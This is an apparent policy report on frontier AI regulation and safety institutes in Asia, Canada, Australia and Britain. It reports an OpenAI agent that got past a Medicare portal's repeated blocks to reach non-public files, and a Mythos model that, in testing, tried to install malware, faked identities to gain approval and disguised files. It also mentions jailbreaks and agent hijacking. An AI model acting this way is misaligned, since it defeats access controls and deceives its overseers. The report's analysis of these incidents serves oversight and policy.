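The rules would cover services based on their performance and their use in Japan. Training compute is one possible measure of performance, though the draft sets no threshold. The working group wanted to include foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan, but was wary of placing the same duties on companies that only build a regulated model into their own products.

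Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted reports to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme that Japan launched, to count towards the legal duty. Google warned against rigid rules and pre-release duties, and wanted incident reporting limited to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, argued that rules that did not cover foreign services would disadvantage domestic companies.

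Google's version would exclude near misses. Even the government's draft would probably not cover the kind of break-in that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer, because the draft excludes services with no intended users in Japan and no link to the country, and a model still being tested in California has no Japanese users.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act has been in force since 22 January 2026. FPF describes it as a middle course between Japan's promotion of AI and the EU's detailed duties. It bans no AI practices. Companies that use AI in "high-impact" areas such as healthcare, energy and public services must have a risk management plan, protect users, have a person oversee the AI and explain its results as far as technically possible. Providers of generative AI must tell people they are dealing with AI.

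Article 32 covers frontier models through a compute threshold, which the implementing presidential decree sets at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Above that level, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The article does not require developers to get the ministry's permission for a release or to have an outside body test the system.

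A common rule of thumb shows how high the threshold is. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the Korean threshold, though it exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. To reach 10²⁶, the same model would need about 83 trillion tokens. (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count in this formula.)

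South Korea applies two conditions in addition to compute. The system must be among the most technologically advanced in use, and its risks must be able to affect life, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. When the act took effect, the ministry held that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions.

On compute, that was already doubtful. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The newest American models have very probably passed the threshold too, though developers rarely publish their training compute. Even so, the ministry might not treat any of these models as covered, because the additional conditions let it decide that a very large model is still outside Article 32.

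Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training ends, while nobody can know all of its dangerous abilities in advance. They are also crude, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire much of its skill. However, the Korean government can change its threshold by decree. Japan's draft would be more flexible still, leaving the technical details to guidelines, which are quicker to update but give companies less certainty.

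Foreign developers with no address or office in South Korea need a domestic representative if they meet any of the thresholds set by the decree: total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results and deals with the ministry, so officials have a contact who is subject to Korean law.

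The maximum fine is 30 million won, which FPF converts to about $21,000. A company can be fined for failing to give users the required notice, failing to appoint a representative, or ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects its Article 32 duties would therefore receive an order before any fine, much as under the Japanese proposal. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would generally not impose fines except in serious cases. That period ends in January 2027 at the earliest, so fines were still mostly suspended at the start of December 2026.

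### China's rules for AI services

China regulates AI through a series of narrower measures. The most important for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI of August 2023, which apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing.

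Under a 2024 technical standard for assessments, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable. The list of risks starts with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a hidden label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible or audible notice.

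Rules on services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft mainly addressed emotional dependence. It would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user talked about suicide.

None of these measures specifically targets frontier risk. They have no compute threshold, and a provider's duties depend on the public service it offers, not on whether its model could help build a weapon or escape human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses these dangers but is not binding. A company could in principle train a dangerous model for internal use without triggering the 2023 measures, although other Chinese laws would still apply. The measures also offer little protection to foreign users of Chinese open-weight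 models, because they cover only services within mainland China.

### Do penalties work better than naming?

The fines in the Japanese and South Korean plans are too small to matter much financially to a leading developer. South Korea's maximum is $21,000, and a developer that expects to earn millions from a release would not delay it to avoid that fine. The figure Nikkei reported for Japan is about thirty times as large, but still below California's $1 million ceiling.

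Small fines can still be useful because they can also affect a company's reputation. A fine turns an ignored request into an official finding that the company broke the law, and a bank or ministry that buys the company's models may take that more seriously than a minister's complaint. Publicly naming the company is easier and faster, but it works only if customers care and the government knows what happened. Japan's experience with uncooperative companies suggests that a power to demand information is more useful than a higher fine.

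An order to suspend a service could cost a developer far more than any of these fines, since it would lose its customers in that country. China can credibly threaten this because it has a huge domestic market, its own developers and the technical means to block foreign services. South Korea's ministry can also order a company to stop a violation. But, as in Britain, blocking a leading American model would hurt local customers, so the power is easier to use against a minor service than against the frontier models that the compute threshold is meant to cover.

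### AI laws in other countries

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk. It took effect in March 2026, with extra time for systems already in use to comply. Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans some manipulative uses and requires labels on AI-generated content. Brazil's Senate approved a broader, risk-based bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

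## How do Canada, Australia, Singapore and India manage without a frontier AI law?

Canada drafted a general AI law and then let it lapse. Australia proposed mandatory rules in 2024, shelved them in 2025 and promised different ones in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks. India briefly told companies to get permission for some models in 2024, but has preferred guidelines since. All four countries have safety institutes, but these cannot compel developers to do anything.

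### Canada's failed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten the privacy rules for business. The act would have applied to "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, check that the precautions worked, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the maximum was C$25 million or 5%. Fines of that size would matter even to a leading developer, unlike South Korea's $21,000 fine.

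The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so MPs could not tell whom it would cover. Critics also complained that the government had consulted too little before drafting it, and that the commissioner enforcing it would work inside the department that promotes the industry. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that listed the kinds of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose models. The amendments made the bill less vague but gave the parliamentary committee almost a new bill to study. The committee had not finished when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025, after Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the bill lapsed.

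Mark Carney's government, elected in April 2025, did not bring the bill back. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister, and within weeks Solomon said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. He wanted to focus on getting Canadians to use AI and on the economic benefits.

Canada still has a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, which the government published in September 2023 as a stopgap until the act took effect. Developers who sign it agree to have outsiders audit systems for public use before release, to test these systems by attacking them, and to publish information about what they can and can't do. Developers also agree to keep a database of incidents reported after deployment, but they don't have to share it with the government. The early signatories were mainly Canadian companies such as Telus, BlackBerry and Cohere, a Toronto developer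 of language models, so the code had the least influence on the foreign companies that develop frontier models.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It funds academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and runs government projects through the National Research Council. It can study a model that a company agrees to provide. On 3 December 2026 Solomon gave it another C$2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). A few days earlier the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

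### Solomon's programme in 2026

Solomon's national strategy, *AI for All*, came out in June 2026 with an initial C$2.7 billion. In a July interview, he called AI a foundational technology and argued that Canada needs digital alternatives under its own control (Nichols, *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, 2026). He told the University of Waterloo's student newspaper that his AI Compute Access Fund subsidizes half of a company's computing costs, or 80% if the company uses a Canadian provider (Imprint, *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI*, 2026).

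The federal budget of 5 November continued in the same direction. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, lists an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere and plans to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing capacity. Canada is also putting C$150 million into LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI, and Germany is adding €100 million.

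The money for LawZero is three times the Canadian institute's original five-year budget, and the possible stake in Cohere is 32 times that budget. LawZero may well do more for safety than a slightly larger institute would, but it is a research organisation with no public duty to check anyone else's models. The stake in Cohere would make the government part-owner of the Canadian company that a frontier AI law would be most likely to cover.

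By November 2026 there was little sign of a frontier AI law in Canada. The budget promised regulatory frameworks for digital safety and data protection, which overlap with AI but do not deal specifically with frontier developers. Osler's *Legislative Update Report No. 2026-22* (2026) lists the federal bills introduced between 5 and 18 November, and none has AI in its title. Solomon, the AI minister, sounded more worried than he had a year before. On 10 November he said that the safety of Canadians and their data was the first priority (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). He has responded mostly through diplomacy, including a proposal for a global board on technology risks. In September he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

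### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test and monitor their systems, keep records, allow human control and give people a way to challenge decisions. The tenth guardrail was a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had complied with the others. On the same day the department published a voluntary standard that was almost identical except for the tenth guardrail.

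The Australian government never turned the proposal into a bill. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing it until reviews of existing laws had shown where the gaps were. The National AI Plan of December 2025 took a similar approach. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, lists reviews of copyright, healthcare and medical-device software. As part of the copyright review, the government has already ruled out an exception that would have let AI companies mine Australian works without permission.

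There is a sensible argument for this, since the medicines regulator already oversees diagnostic software, and a second set of AI rules for the same product could mean two assessments with little gain in safety. But a sector-by-sector review, like Britain's white paper, will probably miss risks such as those from an agent in training at an American company. The ten guardrails proposed in 2024 didn't include a duty to notify the government of an incident either, so they might not have helped much in the case that changed the government's mind.

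The same plan set aside about A$30 million for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which started work in 2026 inside the industry department. The institute tests models, tracks new capabilities and advises regulators, but has no enforcement powers.

Australia has been willing to regulate technology companies in other fields. In November 2026 its parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care for online services, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. The American ambassador had objected that the law would fall disproportionately on American companies, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. Fear of Washington is therefore a weak explanation for why Australia has no frontier AI law. A likelier reason is that, until September 2026, few Australians could point to any harm such a law would have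 prevented.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending tried to access a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked it several times, but the agent found another way in, reached non-public files and was able to write data to an internal server, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*. The model was a prototype still in training.

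OpenAI says that it learned of the break-in in August, that the access was unintentional and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. It told the Australian government in September. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the message went to a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

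From June until some time in August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so a duty to report incidents could not have shortened that part of the delay. A duty to monitor agents during training might have shortened it, for example by requiring OpenAI to record every connection from its training environment to outside computers and to check the records promptly for repeated attempts to get past a website's refusal. Such attempts are fairly easy to spot once someone checks the records.

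OpenAI knew about the break-in in August, but the government did not learn of it until September. A reporting deadline would have applied here, but its effect would have depended on its length. A 72-hour limit, counted from when the company found out, would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. Under a 15-day limit like California's, a company that discovered the break-in at the end of August could have waited until mid-September. California's law also mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so it might not cover a minor intrusion into a statistics portal.

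A useful rule would therefore have to cover models still in training and incidents in which nobody loses personal data. It would also have to designate a government office to receive urgent reports around the clock. If the government had named one, OpenAI would have had no excuse for using a general inbox, and officials wouldn't have depended on somebody opening the email.

Australia already had several reporting duties, but they were written for victims. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses to report ransomware, an obligation listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *appendix b status of horizon 1 initiatives*. Privacy law requires an organisation to give notice when a leak of personal data is likely to cause serious harm. The Medicare case involved no ransom and, as far as investigators could tell, no personal data. The developer of the AI system that broke in was the party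 that knew about it.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of security incidents caused by their agents. They conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which draws on Reuters. Both companies have reason to support a general duty, because a company that reports voluntarily takes criticism that a competitor with the same problem can avoid by keeping quiet. It is also easy to support a rule before its deadline and fine have been set.

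### Could Australia have punished OpenAI?

Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. A reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age, which is published by the country's professional body for technology workers. Hacking offences generally require a person to have acted with knowledge or intent. No employee seems to have wanted the agent to enter the portal, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person.

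The government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, which suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop that. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the harm. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024, under which a company has a defence if it had adequate procedures. It is much less clear what counts as reasonable steps for AI, because accepted methods for containing agents barely exist. The courts would probably look at guidelines and industry practice, so voluntary standards could gain legal weight.

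The review's 18 recommendations are public, but its full text remains secret, so outsiders can't check its account of how the agent got in. Albanese suggested that the secrecy was for national security reasons.

### The law Australia now plans

On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies. The plan has six duties, according to the law firm summary in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to:

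- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes

The duty on security during development covers the months in which OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion, and the duty to notify covers what followed. The protections would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, so a company could in principle have to report on an unreleased model because it sells a different one to Australians. This would avoid a gap in Japan's draft reform, which excludes services with no intended users in Japan. Australia also has some bargaining power, because OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney.

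The announcement came without a draft law. It does not define a frontier AI company or an incident, and it gives no figure for the "significant penalties". The reporting deadline is also uncertain, since Piper Alderman's summary says companies must report "rapidly", while CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says "immediately". Reports disagree about who will test the models. Information Age says the safety institute will test them and a new regulator will enforce the rules, but ČT24 says the regulator will do the testing.

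A parliamentary committee added some detail in its final report, which contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a proposal for evaluators to work inside laboratories with employee-like access. Laboratories that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through safety institutes in other countries. This is realistic because Australia could not practically place its own evaluators in every American company, but it leaves Australia dependent on foreign institutes and on the companies' willingness to admit their evaluators.

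The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory report as grounds for penalising it. They could still investigate independently and impose a penalty on the evidence they found. A developer that expects to be penalised because of its own report has a strong reason to decide that an odd event was not an incident. A government that mainly wants to hear about break-ins quickly will therefore probably have to give up some fines. The rapid review recommended exploring similar protection for reports of near misses, which Britain's clause mostly leaves out.

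The Australian Computer Society asked where the institute would find people to test models and investigate incidents. The question is reasonable, because the institute began with about A$30 million and has to compete on salary with the companies it would examine.

The Australian government expects to introduce the bill to parliament in early 2027. It was already planning some kind of legislation before the Medicare case became public. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might include mandatory reporting. The plan was unchanged on 24 November, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. Until a law passes, officials are relying on cyber defence. In advice under its Protective Security Policy Framework, the government warns agencies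 of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes old software and poor security habits more dangerous, and tells them to get the basics of cyber security right.

### Singapore's testing tools

Singapore has not tried to pass a general AI law. It combines voluntary frameworks with rules for particular sectors (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). Some of these rules are strict, such as a 2024 law that bans realistic fake videos of candidates during elections.

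Most of Singapore's frameworks come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including incident reporting, outside testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. In January 2026 it added a framework for agents. Under this framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make named people responsible for it, put technical controls around it and explain to users what it can do. For example, a company might let an agent read customers' orders but require an employee to approve any refund above a certain amount.

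AI Verify turns some of this advice into tests. It is a software toolkit, first released in 2022, that a company runs on its own computers. It measures properties such as whether a model performs equally well for different groups, and combines the results with a checklist of the company's procedures. The company then gets a report, which has no pass mark. The original toolkit suited models that classify or predict, such as one that scores loan applications, so in 2024 Singapore released another tool, Project Moonshot, which tests language models with standard questions and simulated attacks.

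On 14 October 2026 IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The accreditation scheme may prove more important. A hospital that buys an AI product can't easily judge whether the supplier's tester was competent, but its contract can require an accredited one. If Singapore ever wanted to make testing compulsory, it would already have a list of approved testers.

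In July, IMDA also tried to help consumers directly by publishing guidelines for an information card about chatbots (Singapore Business Review, *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency*, 2026).

This strategy is very useful for a small country. A foreign company can refuse Singapore's orders without losing much, but it may use Singapore's tests because they are free and save it the work of designing its own. Other governments can copy the tests too, and Singapore has led joint testing with several of them. The weakness is that a company chooses what to test and whether to publish the result. The tools also suit organisations that deploy AI better than developers that train it. For example, neither OpenAI nor Singapore would have learned from AI Verify that an agent in training was breaking into a foreign website.

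In 2024, the government made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University Singapore's safety institute. The institute develops testing methods and takes part in international exercises, but it can't require developers to hand over a model. The government works with frontier AI companies through partnerships, such as one on frontier AI safety that IMDA and Microsoft announced in June (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026).

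Singapore has clear economic reasons for this gentle approach. On 16 November the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to companies in Singapore and four other countries. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded that she wanted Singapore to remain "a favourable place for AI companies" and noted that about 6,000 American companies operate there, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities in the country.

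Singapore is more willing to use binding law on infrastructure within its borders. Its new Digital Infrastructure Bill would license data centres and major cloud providers, according to the summary in Withers' *Singapore Business Updates* (2026). Licensing could make a data centre more secure and reliable, but the government would not know from a licence alone which models ran there.

### India's reliance on existing law

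For two weeks in March 2024, India came close to much stricter regulation. On 1 March its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Founders and investors protested, and the minister said the advisory was not meant for start-ups. By 15 March the ministry had replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning that the output might be unreliable.

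The advisory's legal force was doubtful from the start, since an advisory is not a statute. It was also hard to apply, because all language models are unreliable to some degree and the text gave no test for deciding which ones needed permission.

The governance guidelines of November 2025 are far milder. They set out seven principles, including one that favours innovation over restraint, and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. According to the guidelines, existing statutes already cover many of the harms. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act can be used against impersonation by fake video, and the data protection act governs the use of personal data in training. However, the data protection act was not yet fully in effect, because the government had given companies until 2027 to comply with its main duties.

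The guidelines also propose a group of officials to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise it and a national database of AI incidents. Organisations would report incidents without fear of punishment, so that the government could spot patterns. Like Canada's code, the database would depend on companies choosing to report the incidents they know about.

India does make binding rules when a harm is visible and politically urgent. Since February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated content and take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The rules took effect in the same month that India hosted the AI summit in New Delhi. They cover the content users see and do not regulate how developers test their models.

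India's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other research bodies with a small centre. Its early projects covered subjects such as bias and fake media detection, as well as tools suited to India's many languages. It does research and gives advice but has no authority over developers.

India's case for relying on existing law is somewhat stronger than its lack of an AI act suggests. Courts and regulators know the existing statutes, and a new agency would need scarce technical staff. With hundreds of millions of internet users, India is also much better placed than Singapore to set conditions on access to its market. The guidelines mostly don't use this advantage, perhaps because India also wants AI companies' data centres and investment.

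### Who would have to report the next break-in?

All four countries have laws on reporting cyber incidents, and some of the deadlines are very short.

| Country | Who must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Operators of critical infrastructure | 12 hours for the most serious incidents, 72 hours for others |
| Canada | Businesses that hold personal data, if a breach creates a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible |
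| Singapore | Owners of computer systems that essential services depend on | 2 hours |
| India | Companies, service providers and government bodies | 6 hours after noticing an incident |

In Australia, Canada and Singapore, these duties fall on the victim of an attack. India's directions are broader. They apply to any company that notices an incident, and the incidents they list include unauthorised access to a computer system. A lawyer could argue that this covers a developer that finds its own agent inside a ministry's server. But that would stretch rules written for ordinary hacking, and India would struggle to enforce them against a company in San Francisco that had kept the discovery to itself.

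The four governments are also reluctant to put conditions on companies whose products and investment they want. Canada spends on its own developers, Singapore writes tests for others to use, and India adapts its existing statutes one harm at a time. Australia took a similar approach until it was the victim of a break-in, and it promised a regulator within about two months of learning of the incident. If the bill passes in 2027 roughly as announced, OpenAI would have a clear legal duty to tell the Australian government about another such incident. Canada, Singapore and probably India would still rely on the company to tell them voluntarily.

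## What can a safety institute do without legal powers?

Safety institutes without legal powers depend on companies to give them access to models. Britain's AISI has made more use of such voluntary access than almost any other institute. It has tested many of the leading American models before their release, and ministers have used its results to warn businesses about cyber attacks. The arrangement partly broke down in September 2026. Anthropic had withheld a new model from AISI, and the White House had reportedly asked for American models to go through a US review first.

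### Origin, name and budget

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that critics argued it might slow innovation or duplicate work companies were already doing.

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the new name as a shift towards crime and security, and noted that Britain had declined that same week to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks and commit crimes like fraud. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

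Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, complained in January 2026 that the renaming muddled two distinct concepts, safety and security (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Security usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, while safety also covers harm that the system causes by itself. AISI still studies both. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" (*Letter AI Security Institute*). One of AISI's most widely reported findings of 2026 concerned a model that deceived people without being instructed to, which is a safety problem.

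Published figures for AISI's budget vary. The usual figure is about £66 million a year, which is consistent with the £240 million the government reportedly awarded it in 2025 if that award covers between three and four years. Japan's first Basic Plan used a higher figure, about £100 million. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reportedly has about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's £66 million. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The budget matters because people who can test frontier models properly could probably also get well-paid jobs building them.

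No act of Parliament sets out AISI's duties. It began inside the science department, and the Cabinet Office now answers press questions about it. Ministers renamed it without passing a law, and they could change its remit or close it the same way. Parliament also has rather limited control over it. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and work. In September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

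### How a voluntary test works

AISI tests models under agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These agreements give it access to models before release, but it has no legal remedy if a company stops providing that access. The company chooses which models to offer, when and for how long.

The company then gives AISI's researchers access to an unreleased version of the model. They can usually work through a connection to the company's computers, so the company does not have to hand over the model itself. According to Eastern Eye, researchers remove many of the public version's restrictions. Otherwise the model might refuse to write malicious code, and testers could not find out whether it is able to.

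AISI tests both capabilities and safeguards. In a capability test, researchers measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology. In a safeguard test, they try to get past the protections on the version the company plans to sell. It is hard to judge a model from only one of these tests. For example, if a model could help someone make a pathogen, the danger depends a great deal on whether an attacker needs ten minutes or a month to get past its safeguards.

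AISI tells the developer what it found before the wider release, so the company has a chance to fix any problems. It also briefs the government and publishes some of its results. Others stay confidential, partly because a detailed description of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

The developer alone decides whether to release the model. AISI does not approve or ban models, and a company can release one without fixing any of the problems AISI found.

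A voluntary test can also come very late. In early September 2026 the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. AISI may have started earlier, but if most of the work happened in that last week, OpenAI had only days to respond. That is enough time to adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model. Testing this late also could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests.

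### What AISI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI tested it on carrying out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Long attacks are difficult because a model can fail at any step. Suppose that the steps are independent and the model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each one. Its chance of finishing is then

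*P* = *p*³²

To complete an attack 30% of the time, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step. With a 90% chance, it would complete the attack only about 3% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a model can often go back and try something else. But they help explain how a fairly small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that quite often does.

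AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate could be dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, later attempts might be harder, since security staff could notice the first one and close the gap.

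AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, such as taking a program apart to find a flaw, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

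AISI has been open about the method's limits. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI systems, and the tasks cover only part of what a real attack requires. AISI also capped each model at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare results over time. Without the cap, success rates were so high that researchers could not calculate a time horizon, because their longest task would take a human only 12 hours. An attacker who can pay for more computing could therefore probably get more out of these models than the published trend suggests.

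The third result, from the summer, concerned the behaviour of Anthropic's most advanced Mythos model. Eastern Eye reports that during a test, the model tried to install malicious software, made up identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. AISI said it had not previously seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

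One such test cannot show how often a model would behave like this, and AISI tests versions without many of the usual restrictions, so an ordinary customer might never see this behavior. But companies also run models with fewer restrictions in their own tests, and the break-ins disclosed in July happened during company tests.

### Have the findings changed anything?

AISI's clearest effect is on what the British government knows. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the government sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. The letter said that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, and that the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months. Without AISI, ministers would have had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of its own product, and the company had an interest in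 making the model sound impressive.

There is less evidence that AISI has changed what developers do. The best public account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but its most detailed example concerns the American institute. CAISI's experts found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

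CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws in OpenAI's agent because of the company's other protections. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it did this testing after the release.

OpenAI also says that it and its government partners tried to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse, and that this work made them stronger. OpenAI benefits from looking cooperative, so its praise for the institutes is weak evidence. Its admission that outsiders could hijack its product is more convincing, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing flaw.

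AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 shows that safeguards have improved. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. That is a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI had been working with the companies on their safeguards, so it may deserve some of the credit. But companies also have their own reasons to improve safeguards, and nobody knows how quickly they would have done so without AISI. Protection still varied between companies, and AISI's testers could get past the safeguards of every system they had tested.

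There is no well-documented public case in which AISI's findings stopped or delayed a release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release, and that this access had been used to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic may have changed the models in response, but the statement does not establish that. A company could also delay a launch because of AISI and give the public another reason, or none. The lack of a known case is therefore only modest evidence that AISI has no effect on releases.

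### The access dispute of September 2026

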